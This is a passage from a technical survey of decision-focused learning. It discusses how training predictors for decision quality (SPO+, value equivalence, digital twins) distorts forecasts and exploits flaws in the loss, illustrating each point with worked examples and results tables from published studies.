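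Many other lines would have done equally well, because every prediction in the same cone leads to the same decision. The table uses the earlier example of three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. It shows the regret of four predictions on an ordinary day, a day when route A is closed, and a day when a known stop adds 5 minutes to route A.

| Predicted minutes for A, B, C | Sum of squared errors | Regret, ordinary day | Regret, A closed | Regret, 5 minutes added to A |
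|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11, 13.5, 28 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 1,784 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10, 40, 35 | 809 | 0 | 18 | 3 |

On the ordinary day, all four predictions have zero regret and zero SPO+ loss, so training on either loss doesn't favor the accurate ones. The prediction (20, 40, 60) ranks the routes correctly but exaggerates the gap between A and B, so the solver still picks A when the extra stop makes B faster. The prediction (10, 40, 35) also has B and C in the wrong order, which does no harm until A closes.

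The consistency theorem for SPO+ assumes a model that can predict the true average costs, so it does not rule out such predictions when the model is misspecified.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, measured how far decision-trained predictions can be from the true values. They trained the same neural network with squared error and with SPO+ on a simulated network problem. SPO+ reduced regret from 5.06% to 4.63% of the best achievable cost but raised the mean squared error from 0.34 to 1.92. They also used data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities according to how well it expects subsidies to work in each. The true response rates cluster around two values, but the network trained with SPO+ predicted a single cluster. An analyst who read its predictions as response rates would miss the difference between the two groups.

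### Training under one set of constraints and deciding under another

*Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation* (Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano, 2026) comes close to testing a change of constraints. It compares several ways of training return forecasts for a portfolio solver that forbids short selling (selling borrowed shares, which amounts to holding a negative quantity of an asset). One existing method trains on a version of the problem without this ban, because that version can be solved with an exact formula.

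The researchers tested the forecasts on nine funds that track sectors of the American stock market, from 2016 to 2025. They retrained each model every month on the previous four years of data.

| How the forecasts were trained | Sharpe ratio | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.63 | 3.39 |
| Decision loss, without the ban | 0.43 | 3.56 |
| Decision loss, with the ban, by gradient descent | 0.93 | 3.12 |
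| Decision loss, with the ban, by the new method | 1.14 | 2.97 |

Training on decisions helped when the training problem included the ban, but did worse than training for accuracy when it did not. On a second set of funds covering eight countries, decision training without the ban again gave a lower Sharpe ratio (0.63) than training with squared error (0.79).

The ban may not explain the whole difference. The gradient method starts from the parameters learned without the ban and can stop early, which limits overfitting. The new method has a penalty that keeps its parameters near those values. Dividing the money equally among the nine sectors, which requires no forecasts, gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, so only the new method clearly improved on it.

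### Biased forecasts in portfolio optimization

Even when the constraints stay the same, decision-focused training can systematically distort forecasts. Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, studied this with a neural network that forecasts next-day returns on large American stocks. The solver chooses the portfolio $w$ that maximizes $\hat\mu^\top w - \lambda w^\top \Sigma w$, where $\hat\mu$ holds the forecasts, $\Sigma$ describes how the returns vary together and $\lambda$ is the investor's risk aversion.

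If there are no constraints, the earlier formula for the regret gradient becomes simpler. With $\mu$ as the true returns, training moves the forecasts in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \hat\mu)$$

Squared error would move each forecast toward its own true value. With $\Sigma^{-1}$, the update to each forecast also depends on the errors in the others. Suppose two stocks have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, and the model underestimates the first by one point but has the second exactly right. The update direction is then proportional to $(1, -0.9)$, so training raises the first forecast and lowers the second, even though the second was correct. This happens because the solver treats the two stocks as near substitutes and responds mainly to the difference between their forecasts.

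In the experiments, the decision-trained network's forecasts were too high for the stocks that the solver bought and too low for those it left out. These biases persisted throughout the test period, while those of a network trained on squared error fluctuated around zero. The decision-trained forecasts also led to highly concentrated portfolios, which always held five stocks, the minimum possible when no stock could exceed a fifth of the portfolio. With the squared-error network, the average number of stocks rose from 6.1 to 7.5 as risk aversion increased.

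The formula does not fully explain these biases, and the real solver's limits on each holding probably matter more. Without constraints, the direction is zero only when the forecasts are exact, so training would eventually correct any bias if the model were flexible enough. With the limits, the portfolio stays the same when the forecast rises for a stock already at its upper limit or falls for a stock the solver has already excluded, so the training loss does not penalize these exaggerated forecasts.

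Lee, Bae and Jeon call the biases "features, not flaws", since the portfolios performed better. That is reasonable for an investor who only wants the portfolio. But the forecasts are too high for the stocks the investor holds, so they overstate what the portfolio will earn. Decision-focused training can therefore reduce regret while increasing what Smith and Winkler call disappointment.

### When the data change

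A model may also be used on data unlike its training data. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) tested this case in *3D-Learning*, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The task is to predict how much text a language-model service will need to process in each period and then reserve computing capacity. Reserving too little degrades the service, while reserving too much wastes energy. The researchers trained on conversations from 2023 and tested on several other datasets, including requests for computer code.

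| Test data | Distance from training data | Regret, ordinary decision-focused training | Regret, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, 2023 | 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Conversations, 2024 | 0.096 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Code, 2024 | 0.101 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Code, 2023 and 2024 | 0.157 | 0.68 | 0.31 |

Regret here is a share of the best achievable performance. It rose about fivefold on the 2024 code requests, which are furthest from the training data, but fell slightly on the 2024 conversations, which are almost as far away. The size of a shift is therefore a poor predictor of how much regret will rise. In Liu's two-route example, the decision-trained line places the switch between routes at the right feature value, so it would keep choosing well even if the new feature values were distributed very differently.

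The robust method trains the predictor against a second model, which generates artificial data designed to make the predictor's decisions as bad as possible, within a limit on how far that data can depart from the real data. This roughly halved regret on the code requests. It also more than halved regret on the 2023 conversations, where there was almost no shift, so some of the benefit may come simply from more varied training data.

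The main comparison has no ordinary accuracy-trained model, so it cannot show whether decision-focused training performs worse than accuracy training on new data. Wen and colleagues did compare decision loss with squared error within their robust method. Decision loss gave results 6.1% better on average, but squared error was slightly better on three of the seven test datasets, including the one with the largest shift.

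### Mixing in a prediction loss

The usual reply to these problems is to train on both goals. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggested combining regret with squared error to avoid their odd-looking lines:

$$\alpha \cdot \text{regret} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{squared error}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, this is ordinary two-stage training, and when it is 1, training optimizes only the decision. A small weight on squared error can break ties between predictions with equal regret by favoring the most accurate.

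Lee, Bae and Jeon tested five values of $\alpha$ on two groups of stocks, each at four levels of risk aversion. The table shows the Sharpe ratios averaged over those four levels.

| Weight on regret, $\alpha$ | Dow Jones 30 stocks | S&P 100 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Mixing clearly helped on the Dow Jones stocks, but on the S&P 100 the pure decision loss did best on average. The paper reports that intermediate weights consistently beat both extremes. One of them did have the highest Sharpe ratio in six of the eight cases, but the paper tested three intermediate weights and two extremes, so an intermediate weight was more likely to come first by luck. The best weight also varied from case to case, and a developer would have to choose it before seeing the test results.

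A fixed weight can also fail because the two losses differ greatly in scale. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) compared the gradients of the two losses while training a model to allocate an advertising budget. The prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long as the decision gradient, and the two often pointed in conflicting directions. With equal weights, the prediction loss would dominate almost every step.

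Their method first scales both gradients to length 1, giving directions $u_{\text{pred}}$ and $u_{\text{dec}}$. It then moves the parameters along

$$\alpha_t\, u_{\text{pred}} + u_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\alpha_t$ starts near 1 and falls toward 0 during training. At first, the step lies halfway between the two directions and so reduces both losses, unless the directions are exactly opposite. Later steps increasingly follow the decision loss. Jeon and colleagues report lower regret than competing methods on three problems. Because the prediction loss fades out, though, it serves mainly to make training more stable, and accuracy can still deteriorate near the end.

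Yang and colleagues instead put a hard limit on the drift. They first train a model for accuracy, then use SPO+ to learn a correction that multiplies each prediction by a factor between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, for a chosen $\epsilon$.

| Method on the DiDi data | Regret | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained for accuracy | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
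| Decision trees with a limited correction | 2.39% | 0.49 |

The limited correction matched the regret of the SPO+ network with about a quarter of its squared error, so most of the drift was unnecessary on this problem. But the correction cannot make up for a poor starting model. On one simulated portfolio problem, it reduced regret only from 16.08% to 15.97%, while an ordinary neural network trained for accuracy reached 14.46%.

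### Learned models that feed planners

The same issues arise in model-based reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a model to predict a system's next state, such as a robot's position and speed, from its current state and the action taken. A planner, which serves as the solver, then searches for the actions that would earn the most reward according to the model.

Developers usually train the model to maximize likelihood, the probability it assigns to the transitions in the data, even though they want high reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem "objective mismatch" and examined 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on data from near-optimal runs tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data that covered the full range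 of states had no clear relationship to reward.

They also searched for changes to a cart model that would reduce its reward without reducing its likelihood. Altering only the last layer of the network, which holds about 1% of its parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same before and after, except for a brief difference that was enough to upset the balance. The result shows that high likelihood does not rule out poor control, but because the search was deliberate, it does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

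A less artificial test tracked the cart models during training. For the models that performed best, reward peaked and then declined while the likelihood on held-out data kept improving. Stopping at the highest likelihood would therefore have given a worse model for control than stopping when reward peaked.

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near the best path they knew. This helped when there were few training examples. But when they restricted the data too closely to that path, performance fell, because the planner sometimes left the path and the model had not learned what happened elsewhere. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find.

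### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of which errors a planner can ignore. A value function $v$ assigns each state an estimate of the future reward available from it. Planners improve these estimates with the Bellman operator, which adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state:

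$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes in state $s$, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it gives the same result as the environment for every pair of policy and value function.

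Suppose an action leads to state X, worth 0, or state Y, worth 10, with equal probability. A model that always predicts state Z, worth 5, gives the correct expected value, so a planner using it would make the same decisions as with the true model, even though the action never leads to Z. If a new task makes Z worthless and leaves the values of X and Y unchanged, the model values the action at 0, but the correct value is still 5.

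Grimm and colleagues also show when such a model can be reused. They prove that the equivalence extends to any value function that is a weighted sum of those used in training, and to any policy whose action probabilities in each state are a weighted sum of those of the training policies. There is no guarantee outside these combinations. Developers face a similar question about reuse when they train a new policy with a reward model.

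Adding policies and value functions leaves fewer equivalent models. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, known rewards, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent value functions, the set of equivalent models has dimension at most

$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

A model trained for enough different purposes has to be accurate. For example, a transition model for an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free parameters. Requiring it to be equivalent to the true model for four policies and five value functions leaves at most 200 free. With ten value functions, only the true model qualifies.

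This also explains the appeal of training for only a few purposes. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that a model trained this way can ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task, which saves capacity. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model with the highest likelihood in a limited class may not be value equivalent even when another model in that class is. On two small grid tasks and the cart, training for value equivalence led to better policies than training for likelihood, especially when the models were small. But a model trained for only a few purposes may do poorly on a later task that depends on something it left out.

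### Value-aware losses in random environments

Grimm and colleagues suggest that value equivalence helps explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play board games and video games by planning with a learned model. MuZero's training compares the values its model predicts with values estimated from actual play. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that losses that make this comparison, as normally used, are uncalibrated, meaning that minimizing them does not always recover the correct model or value function.

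The example with states X, Y and Z shows how randomness can cause this. Suppose the loss draws one next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and the value observed in the environment. The true model and the environment each draw X or Y with equal probability. The two values match half the time and differ by 10 otherwise, so the average loss is 50. The model that always predicts Z is off by 5 every time, for a loss of 25. Minimizing the loss would therefore replace the true model with one that has no randomness. If training can also adjust the values, it can lower the loss by moving the values of X and Y toward 5, which shrinks a real difference between them.

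Averaging the predicted value over many draws before squaring would remove this penalty, since both models would have a loss of 25. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections to the losses. They find that models without randomness can predict values accurately, as in this example, but that calibrated models with randomness still have an advantage.

### Simulators trained to rank policies

A digital twin is a simulator of a particular real system, such as a patient or a factory, that people use to compare plans before trying them. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) trains digital twins to rank candidate policies correctly. It proves that even the most accurate version of a misspecified model will rank some policies wrongly under some reward function. This result motivates the method but does not by itself favor it, because any imperfect simulator would misrank some policies under some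 reward function.

An example from the paper shows both the benefit and the risk. An action $a$ changes the state of a system by $a - a^3$ on average, and a higher state is better. The twin can only learn a straight line, $\beta a$. The training data contain actions spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, and the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.35, so the twin predicts that positive actions lower the state. But the candidate policies use actions of −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and in this range positive actions raise the state. Training the twin on the ranking of the policies gives the line a positive slope, which puts them in the right order.

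But someone might later use the same twin to compare actions of −1.2 and 1.2. The true changes are 0.53 and −0.53, so the negative action is better. The accuracy-trained line ranks the two actions correctly, but the decision-targeted line does not.

The full method estimates each policy's value from past data with fitted Q-evaluation, an established technique, so the developer does not need to know the correct ranking. It then trains the twin on a mixture of simulation accuracy and agreement with the estimated ranking. Across six simulated control tasks and five kinds of neural network, the method reduced average regret from 4.08 to 1.88, a drop of 54%, while the squared error of the simulations rose by 17%.

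Training for one kind of decision did not necessarily help with another. Amad and van der Schaar adapted VaGraM, a value-aware method designed for learning a policy, to their ranking problem. It ranked candidates less accurately than likelihood training on all six tasks, although the comparison favored likelihood training, which used the best of five network types for each task.

They also tested their twins on policies not used in training. In a simulation of cancer treatment, they trained the twins on five treatment plans and then used them to rank 11 new policies. The table gives the rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

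| Training of the twin | Correlation, training policies | Correlation, new policies | Regret, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.10 | 0.40 | 96 |
| Likelihood and ranking | 0.64 | 0.50 | 49 |

The decision-targeted twin still did better on the new policies, but its lead in rank correlation shrank from 0.54 to 0.10, a difference that chance could produce over ten runs. The difference in regret is larger but also uncertain, because each figure has a standard error of about 18. The test kept the same reward function, so it does not show how the twin would perform if doctors changed the balance between shrinking the tumor and limiting side effects.

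## How training exploits flaws in the decision loss

A decision-trained model can also fail on the problem its developers built it for, with the same solver and constraints. Some of these failures come from flaws in the decision loss, and others from the gradient or the data.

### Ties and the zero prediction

The all-zero prediction gets a perfect score from any loss that settles ties in the model's favor.

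*Decision-focused predictions via pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Bucarey López, Calderón and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Restated in terms of profit, the example is a company that can fund one of two projects, or neither, in each period. In three past periods, project 1 would have earned 3, 2 and 2, and project 2 would have earned 2, 5 and 0. The model predicts each project's profit with a straight line over time. The last column of the table comes from the paper, and the middle column follows from the same models.

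| Model | Average regret, favorable ties | Average regret, unfavorable ties |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | 0 | 3.33 |
| Least squares | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| SPO+ | 1 | 1 |
| Exact minimum of worst-case regret | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If ties are resolved in a model's favor, the zero model beats every model that avoids ties. Project 1 is best in the first and third periods and project 2 in the second, but two straight lines cross only once, so a model without ties can't get its regret below 0.33. If ties are resolved against the model, the zero model is treated as funding neither project and ranks last. This rule also penalizes least squares, whose two lines happen to cross at the second period. SPO+ avoids ties but always picks project 1.

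An exact optimizer that uses the favorable rule can return the zero model, because no other model has a lower loss. Gradient descent can face a similar problem when the loss shrinks along with the predictions. The contrastive loss, in its simplest form, is the predicted cost of the truly best decision minus that of the solver's decision. Halving every prediction halves this loss, and predicting zero brings it to zero. Another version adds the regret so that predicting zero no longer gives zero loss. But Mandi and colleagues point out that, with an ordinary solver, both versions have the same gradient because training treats the solver's decision as fixed, so the added term corrects the reported loss without changing the training.

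The worst-case definition of regret from Elmachtoub and Grigas removes the flaw. Minimizing it exactly is a pessimistic bilevel problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{w_i \in W^*(f_\theta(x_i))}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(c_i^\top w_i - z^*(c_i)\right)$$

The solver first finds the set $W^*$ of decisions that tie for best under the prediction. The inner maximum then selects the one with the highest true cost, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make that cost as low as possible.

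This repair takes a lot of computation. Bucarey López and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for linear models. They rewrote it as a single quadratic problem and used a commercial solver to tackle two tasks, a 25-node grid and a matching problem with 40 possible pairs. With at most 200 examples and a one-hour limit, the solver could not prove any of its solutions optimal. The gap between its best solution and its best bound ranged from 3% to 62% on the grid and from 6% to 88% on matching.

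Closing the loophole for ties does not prevent overfitting. Faster approximate versions usually had lower training regret than SPO+, but the gains did not always carry over to new data. On one matching problem with 1,000 examples, the version with the lowest training regret reduced it by 39% but reduced test regret by only 5%. On another, it reduced training regret by 12% and raised test regret by 6%.

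### Predictions that grow or shrink

The worst-case rule excludes a prediction of exactly zero but allows predictions very close to it. For the three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes, predicting 0.010, 0.012 and 0.030 minutes still gives zero regret. But the scale of the predictions matters during training, because many methods obtain a gradient by shifting the predicted costs by a fixed amount. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (Spitzer and Sanson, 2026) traces several training failures to a mismatch between the size of this shift and the scale of the predictions.

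Multiplying a prediction by ten moves it ten times as far from the nearest tie. Suppose routes A and B take 10 and 12 minutes, and the training method runs the solver twice, once on the predicted times and once on the predicted times plus the true times. If the model wrongly predicts 130 and 120, the sums are 140 and 132, so the solver picks B both times and the gradient is zero. If the model predicts 1.3 and 1.2 instead, the sums are 11.3 and 13.2, so the solver picks A the second time, and the true times alone effectively determine that choice. The gradient then points toward copying the best past decision, regardless of how many minutes a mistake adds, which Spitzer and Sanson call imitation.

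| Training method | Predictions much larger than the shift | Predictions much smaller than the shift |
|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | Imitation | Gradient ignores the prediction |
| Two solver runs | Zero gradient | Imitation |
| Regret averaged over random noise | Zero gradient | Gradient ignores the prediction |

Imitation can be a reasonable way to learn. The Fenchel–Young loss imitates past decisions by design, and Spitzer and Sanson use it as their standard example. But they object that a developer who chose a method to minimize regret may get something else without noticing.

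The scale of the predictions can drift simply because a neural network's weights change during training. Rescaling can also lower a smoothed loss without changing the decision. With random noise of 1 minute on each predicted time, the wrong prediction (13, 12) has an expected regret of 1.52 minutes. Halving both numbers lowers this to 1.28, although the solver still picks B without the noise. For the correct prediction (12, 13), doubling both numbers lowers the expected regret from 0.48 to 0.16. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking predictions where the model is wrong and enlarging them where it is right.

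The most dramatic case in Spitzer and Sanson's benchmarks is a shortest-path problem on which training with random noise ended with a regret of 126%, against 20% for squared error. They tried two repairs, which rescale the predicted costs before adding the noise:

$$\frac{\hat c}{\lVert \hat c\rVert} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\hat c}{1+\lVert\hat c\rVert/\kappa}$$

The formula on the left gives every prediction a length of 1. The one on the right keeps the length below $\kappa$ and barely changes short predictions. Neither affects the solver's choice. On the problem with 126% regret, the left formula reduced regret to 13% and the right formula reduced it to 16%.

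Most other differences were small. Across 18 combinations of problem and training method, fixing the length raised regret in six and capping it raised regret in four. Spitzer and Sanson acknowledge that these benchmarks do not prove that scale caused the failures, so they built a small problem with one disastrous option. The model learned to avoid that option with the cap, but some training runs without it kept choosing the option. Neither repair guarantees a minimum distance from a tie, since predictions can be large but nearly equal, such as 100 and 100.001.

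### Solving the softened problem instead of the real one

A softened solver can divide traffic between routes, but the real solver that replaces it after training must pick one. A model can therefore learn predictions that work well only when the traffic is divided.

Suppose a feature equals 1 on half the days and 5 on the rest. Route A is 6 minutes faster than route B when the feature is 1 and 4 minutes slower when it is 5. A misspecified model predicts A's advantage as $\beta$ times the feature, so it must favor the same route every day. Always taking A gives an average regret of 2 minutes, and always taking B gives 3. The table shows what happens with quadratic smoothing of strength $\mu=1$.

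| $\beta$ | Share taking A, feature 1 | Share taking A, feature 5 | Average regret, softened solver | Average regret, real solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 40% | 0% | 1.8 | 3 |
| 2 or more | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |

The softened loss is lowest at $\beta=-0.4$, where most of the traffic avoids the worst mistakes. At that value, the real solver sends everyone along route B, the worse of the two fixed choices. The training loss is lower than any loss the real solver could achieve with this model, which is a warning sign.

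Weaker smoothing does not help here, because with $\mu=0.1$, a $\beta$ of −0.04 divides the traffic in exactly the same way. It would help if the developer also fixed the scale of the predictions, but then the loss would become flat almost everywhere and training would stall. Allowing fractions of items in a knapsack problem creates the same risk, because a plan that takes half an item may have no good whole-number equivalent.

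A developer can catch the problem by running the real solver on held-out data and keeping the model with the lowest regret. This check detects a bad model but doesn't indicate how to improve it during training. Published comparisons do not show how common the problem is. Mandi and colleagues found that surrogate losses beat smoothed regret, but the smoothed regret also had large flat regions, so either flaw could have contributed to its worse results.

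### Noise in the recorded costs

The decision loss usually compares each decision with the best one for the costs that occurred. In *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) show that this comparison can mislead training when costs are noisy.

Suppose three routes all take 20 minutes on average. One always takes exactly 20, and the other two vary symmetrically and independently. The steady route is fastest only when both of the others are slow, which happens on a quarter of days. If the others have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, even a steady route that takes 19 minutes is fastest on just 34% of days. So on most days in the past data, the best choice will be one of the unpredictable routes. Schutte and colleagues argue that training also updates the predictions for unpredictable options more often, and those for steady options less often.

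With unlimited data, the model with the lowest average regret on recorded costs also makes the best decisions on average. With few examples, a model can lower its training regret by matching decisions that were best only by chance, while its regret on new data stays high or rises. The solver makes this overfitting worse because a small change in the recorded costs can completely change the best decision.

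Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that rely less on the decision that was best on a single day. The robust optimization loss replaces that decision with one that performs well even if the recorded costs are somewhat wrong. The top-$k$ loss compares the model's decision with the ten best decisions of the day. The nearest-neighbor loss takes the ten examples with the most similar features, averages each one's costs with the day's own, and then averages the regret over the ten.

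The first two losses change only the benchmark that the model's decision is compared with. Because this benchmark does not depend on the prediction, the true gradient of regret stays the same, so these losses work only with methods such as SPO+ that use the best past decision in their training step. The nearest-neighbor loss changes the regret itself and could work with other methods.

The researchers tested these losses with SPO+ and a Fenchel–Young method on shortest paths and on the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of places. With 100 training examples, the robust losses did significantly better in 24 of 36 comparisons and never did significantly worse. With 1,000 examples, they did better in 13 and worse in 4, three of which were on shortest paths without added noise. On real electricity prices, where there was much less data for comparison,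 only two differences were significant, both in favor of the robust losses.

The nearest-neighbor loss was generally the most effective, but it averages over days with similar features, which hides any differences between them that matter for the decision. This is why such losses help most when data are scarce or noisy and can do harm when the recorded costs are already reliable.

### Learned losses away from their sample points

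In Shah and colleagues' advertising task, learned losses that fitted well near the true values could still lead to bad decisions, because the trained model's predictions were not near those values.

In the two-route example, suppose the true times are 10 minutes for route A and 12 for route B, and the developer samples predictions whose gap varies around 2 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.5. The solver's choice changes only if the gap falls below zero, which is four standard deviations away. There is an 85% chance that this happens in none of 5,000 samples. In that case, every sample has zero regret, and the best-fitting weights are zero. Unless the developer sets a minimum weight, the learned loss then gives a perfect score to any prediction, including one that route B is an hour faster than route A.

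Sampling more widely avoids this problem because, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, about 16% of the samples cross the tie. But a simple curve cannot match a sudden jump everywhere, and a wide sample makes the fit depend on errors that the model may never make.

The shape of a learned loss limits how far training can exploit its flaws. According to Schutte and colleagues, Shah and colleagues' learned losses are convex, which makes them practical for training. A weighted squared error with only positive weights is lowest when the prediction matches the recorded costs, so even a flexible model cannot get a perfect score from a senseless prediction. A misspecified model can still go wrong, because it has to trade some errors against others and may use the wrong weights to do so. Schutte and colleagues add that the learned losses are fitted to regret on recorded costs, so they can also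 pick up the noise in those costs.

A developer could sample around the model's current predictions and refit the loss as training proceeds. Each refit would require thousands of solver runs per example, which would use up much of the time the method was supposed to save.

### Repair rules for predicted constraints

If an error in a predicted constraint leads to a decision that can't be carried out, regret is undefined until the developer specifies what happens next. The developer might cut back the plan or add a penalty for breaking the constraint. This rule becomes part of the loss, and training responds to it as it does to every other part.

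The hospital in the earlier example is equally likely to have 80 or 120 free beds. It plans one admission for each bed the model predicts, and cancels admissions if there are too few beds. Suppose the loss depends only on how many patients are admitted, with no penalty for cancellations. A model that predicts 1,000 beds every day then has zero regret, because the hospital always fills every bed and cancels the remaining admissions.

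Adding a penalty for cancellations removes this absurd solution, but what the model learns then depends on the size of the penalty. The true average is 100 beds, but the best constant prediction is 120 if a cancellation is penalized at half the value of an admission, and 80 if it is penalized at twice the value of an admission.

The penalty therefore has to reflect the real harm of a cancelled admission, which can be hard to estimate. Some violations, such as overloading a bridge, also have no acceptable repair. In their paper on risk-averse training, Mandi and colleagues leave predicted constraints to future work because errors in them affect both whether a decision is possible and how good it is.

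### Low average regret with a bad tail

Most decision-focused methods minimize average regret, which can hide rare but severe mistakes. Suppose one road always takes 10 minutes, while another takes 1 minute on 80% of days and 30 minutes on the rest. The variable road has an average regret of 4 minutes, against 7.2 for the steady one. But over each road's worst 10% of days, the variable road has a regret of 20 minutes and the steady one 9.

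Mandi and colleagues built path and knapsack problems with this kind of conflict and compared them with the usual test data. The table shows the average regret over the worst 10% of test cases, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | Reweighted SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, usual data | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Paths, rare large costs | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
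| Knapsack, usual data | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Knapsack, rare losses of value | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

SPO+ had lower tail regret than squared error on the usual data, but about twice as much on the data with rare extremes. Mandi and colleagues attribute this to SPO+ giving every example equal weight. They write that its mean regret was low but report no figures. Another possible cause is that, when costs are skewed, SPO+ tends to favor the option that is faster on most days. Without the mean regret, we cannot tell how much of the high tail regret comes from minimizing an average and how much from this flaw in SPO+.

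Their repair multiplies each example's gradient by a weight

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell_i/\eta-1)}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss, $\eta$ is the 90th percentile of the losses in the current batch, and $\beta$ now controls how sharply the weights change. With $\beta=10$, an example whose loss is 20% above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88, and one 20% below it gets 0.12. The solver and the final predictions keep their usual form, so decisions take no longer to compute.

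The method needs reliable information about rare cases. Mandi and colleagues prove an upper bound on tail regret, but the bound's statistical error term is ten times as large for the worst 10% of cases as for all cases. The training data also contain only one outcome for each set of features. A high loss may mean that the model handles such days badly, or only that an unpredictable delay occurred. The method gives the same weight in both cases, so it can increase the influence of noise.

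Low tail regret is also different from safety. In an example from the paper, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 on the rest. Over the worst 10% of cases for each route, route A's regret is 25 minutes, because route B would have taken only 5, and route B's regret is 10 minutes. Minimizing tail regret therefore selects route B, which is slower on nine days out of ten and averages 36.5 minutes. A dispatcher who wants to avoid long trips should minimize the tail of the travel time instead. *Gen-DFL* (2025) is closer to this goal. It learns a distribution over possible costs and emphasizes the high-risk part, but according to Mandi and colleagues, such methods have to solve a harder problem for each decision.

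### Disturbed and adversarial inputs

A model with low regret on ordinary data may still fail if someone tampers with its features. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested ten decision-focused methods and two-stage training against such attacks. Each attack moves every feature by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises a chosen loss $L$:

$$\tilde x = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

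One attack raises the prediction error and the other raises the regret. An attack on prediction error might raise the predicted times of both routes by the same amount, which leaves the driver's choice unchanged. An attack on regret instead targets the difference between the two predicted times.

On a knapsack problem built from Irish electricity prices, the models with the lowest initial regret held up best against attacks on prediction error and worst against attacks on regret. The models with the highest initial regret showed the opposite pattern. Farhat hypothesizes that a model is fragile when it reaches good decisions through predictions far from the true values. The methods had low prediction errors on a portfolio problem and on route finding across game maps, and there they generally held up well against both kinds of attack.

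Two simpler explanations could account for part of the knapsack result. An attack can do less damage to a model that already makes poor decisions. The attacks on regret also used each method's own training gradient, so a method with an uninformative gradient faces a weaker attack and looks more robust than it is. Farhat did not run these attacks on the two-stage model, so the results don't show whether decision-focused training makes a model more vulnerable than training for accuracy does.

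Features can also be wrong without an attacker. For example, a wind farm's planners may have weather data for the region but not for the exact site. Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026), in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, train linear models against the worst disturbance of the features within a chosen limit, using a convex loss derived from SPO+. They report better results on new data and more stable training on a network flow problem. They also prove conditions that are necessary, but not sufficient, for the method to beat ordinary training. The developer still has to choose how large a disturbance to prepare for.

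### Exploitation and failed learning

To distinguish exploitation from failed learning, a developer can compare the training loss with regret on new data. The developer should measure regret with the real solver, count the worst decision when several tie, and include the real cost of any repairs. If the training loss falls but this regret does not, training is exploiting a flaw. If the training loss levels off while still high, the model has failed to learn.

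| Failure | Where the flaw lies | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Zero predictions with favorable ties | Loss | Exploitation |
| Good decisions only with the softened solver | Loss | Exploitation |
| Learned loss far from its samples | Loss | Exploitation |
| Repairs that cost too little | Loss | Exploitation |
| Low average regret with a bad tail | Loss | Wrong goal, if the developer cares about rare cases |
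| Flat regions and uninformative gradients | Gradient | Failed learning |
| Matching accidental winners in noisy data | Data | Exploitation |
| Disturbed or adversarial features | Data | Fragility of the finished model |

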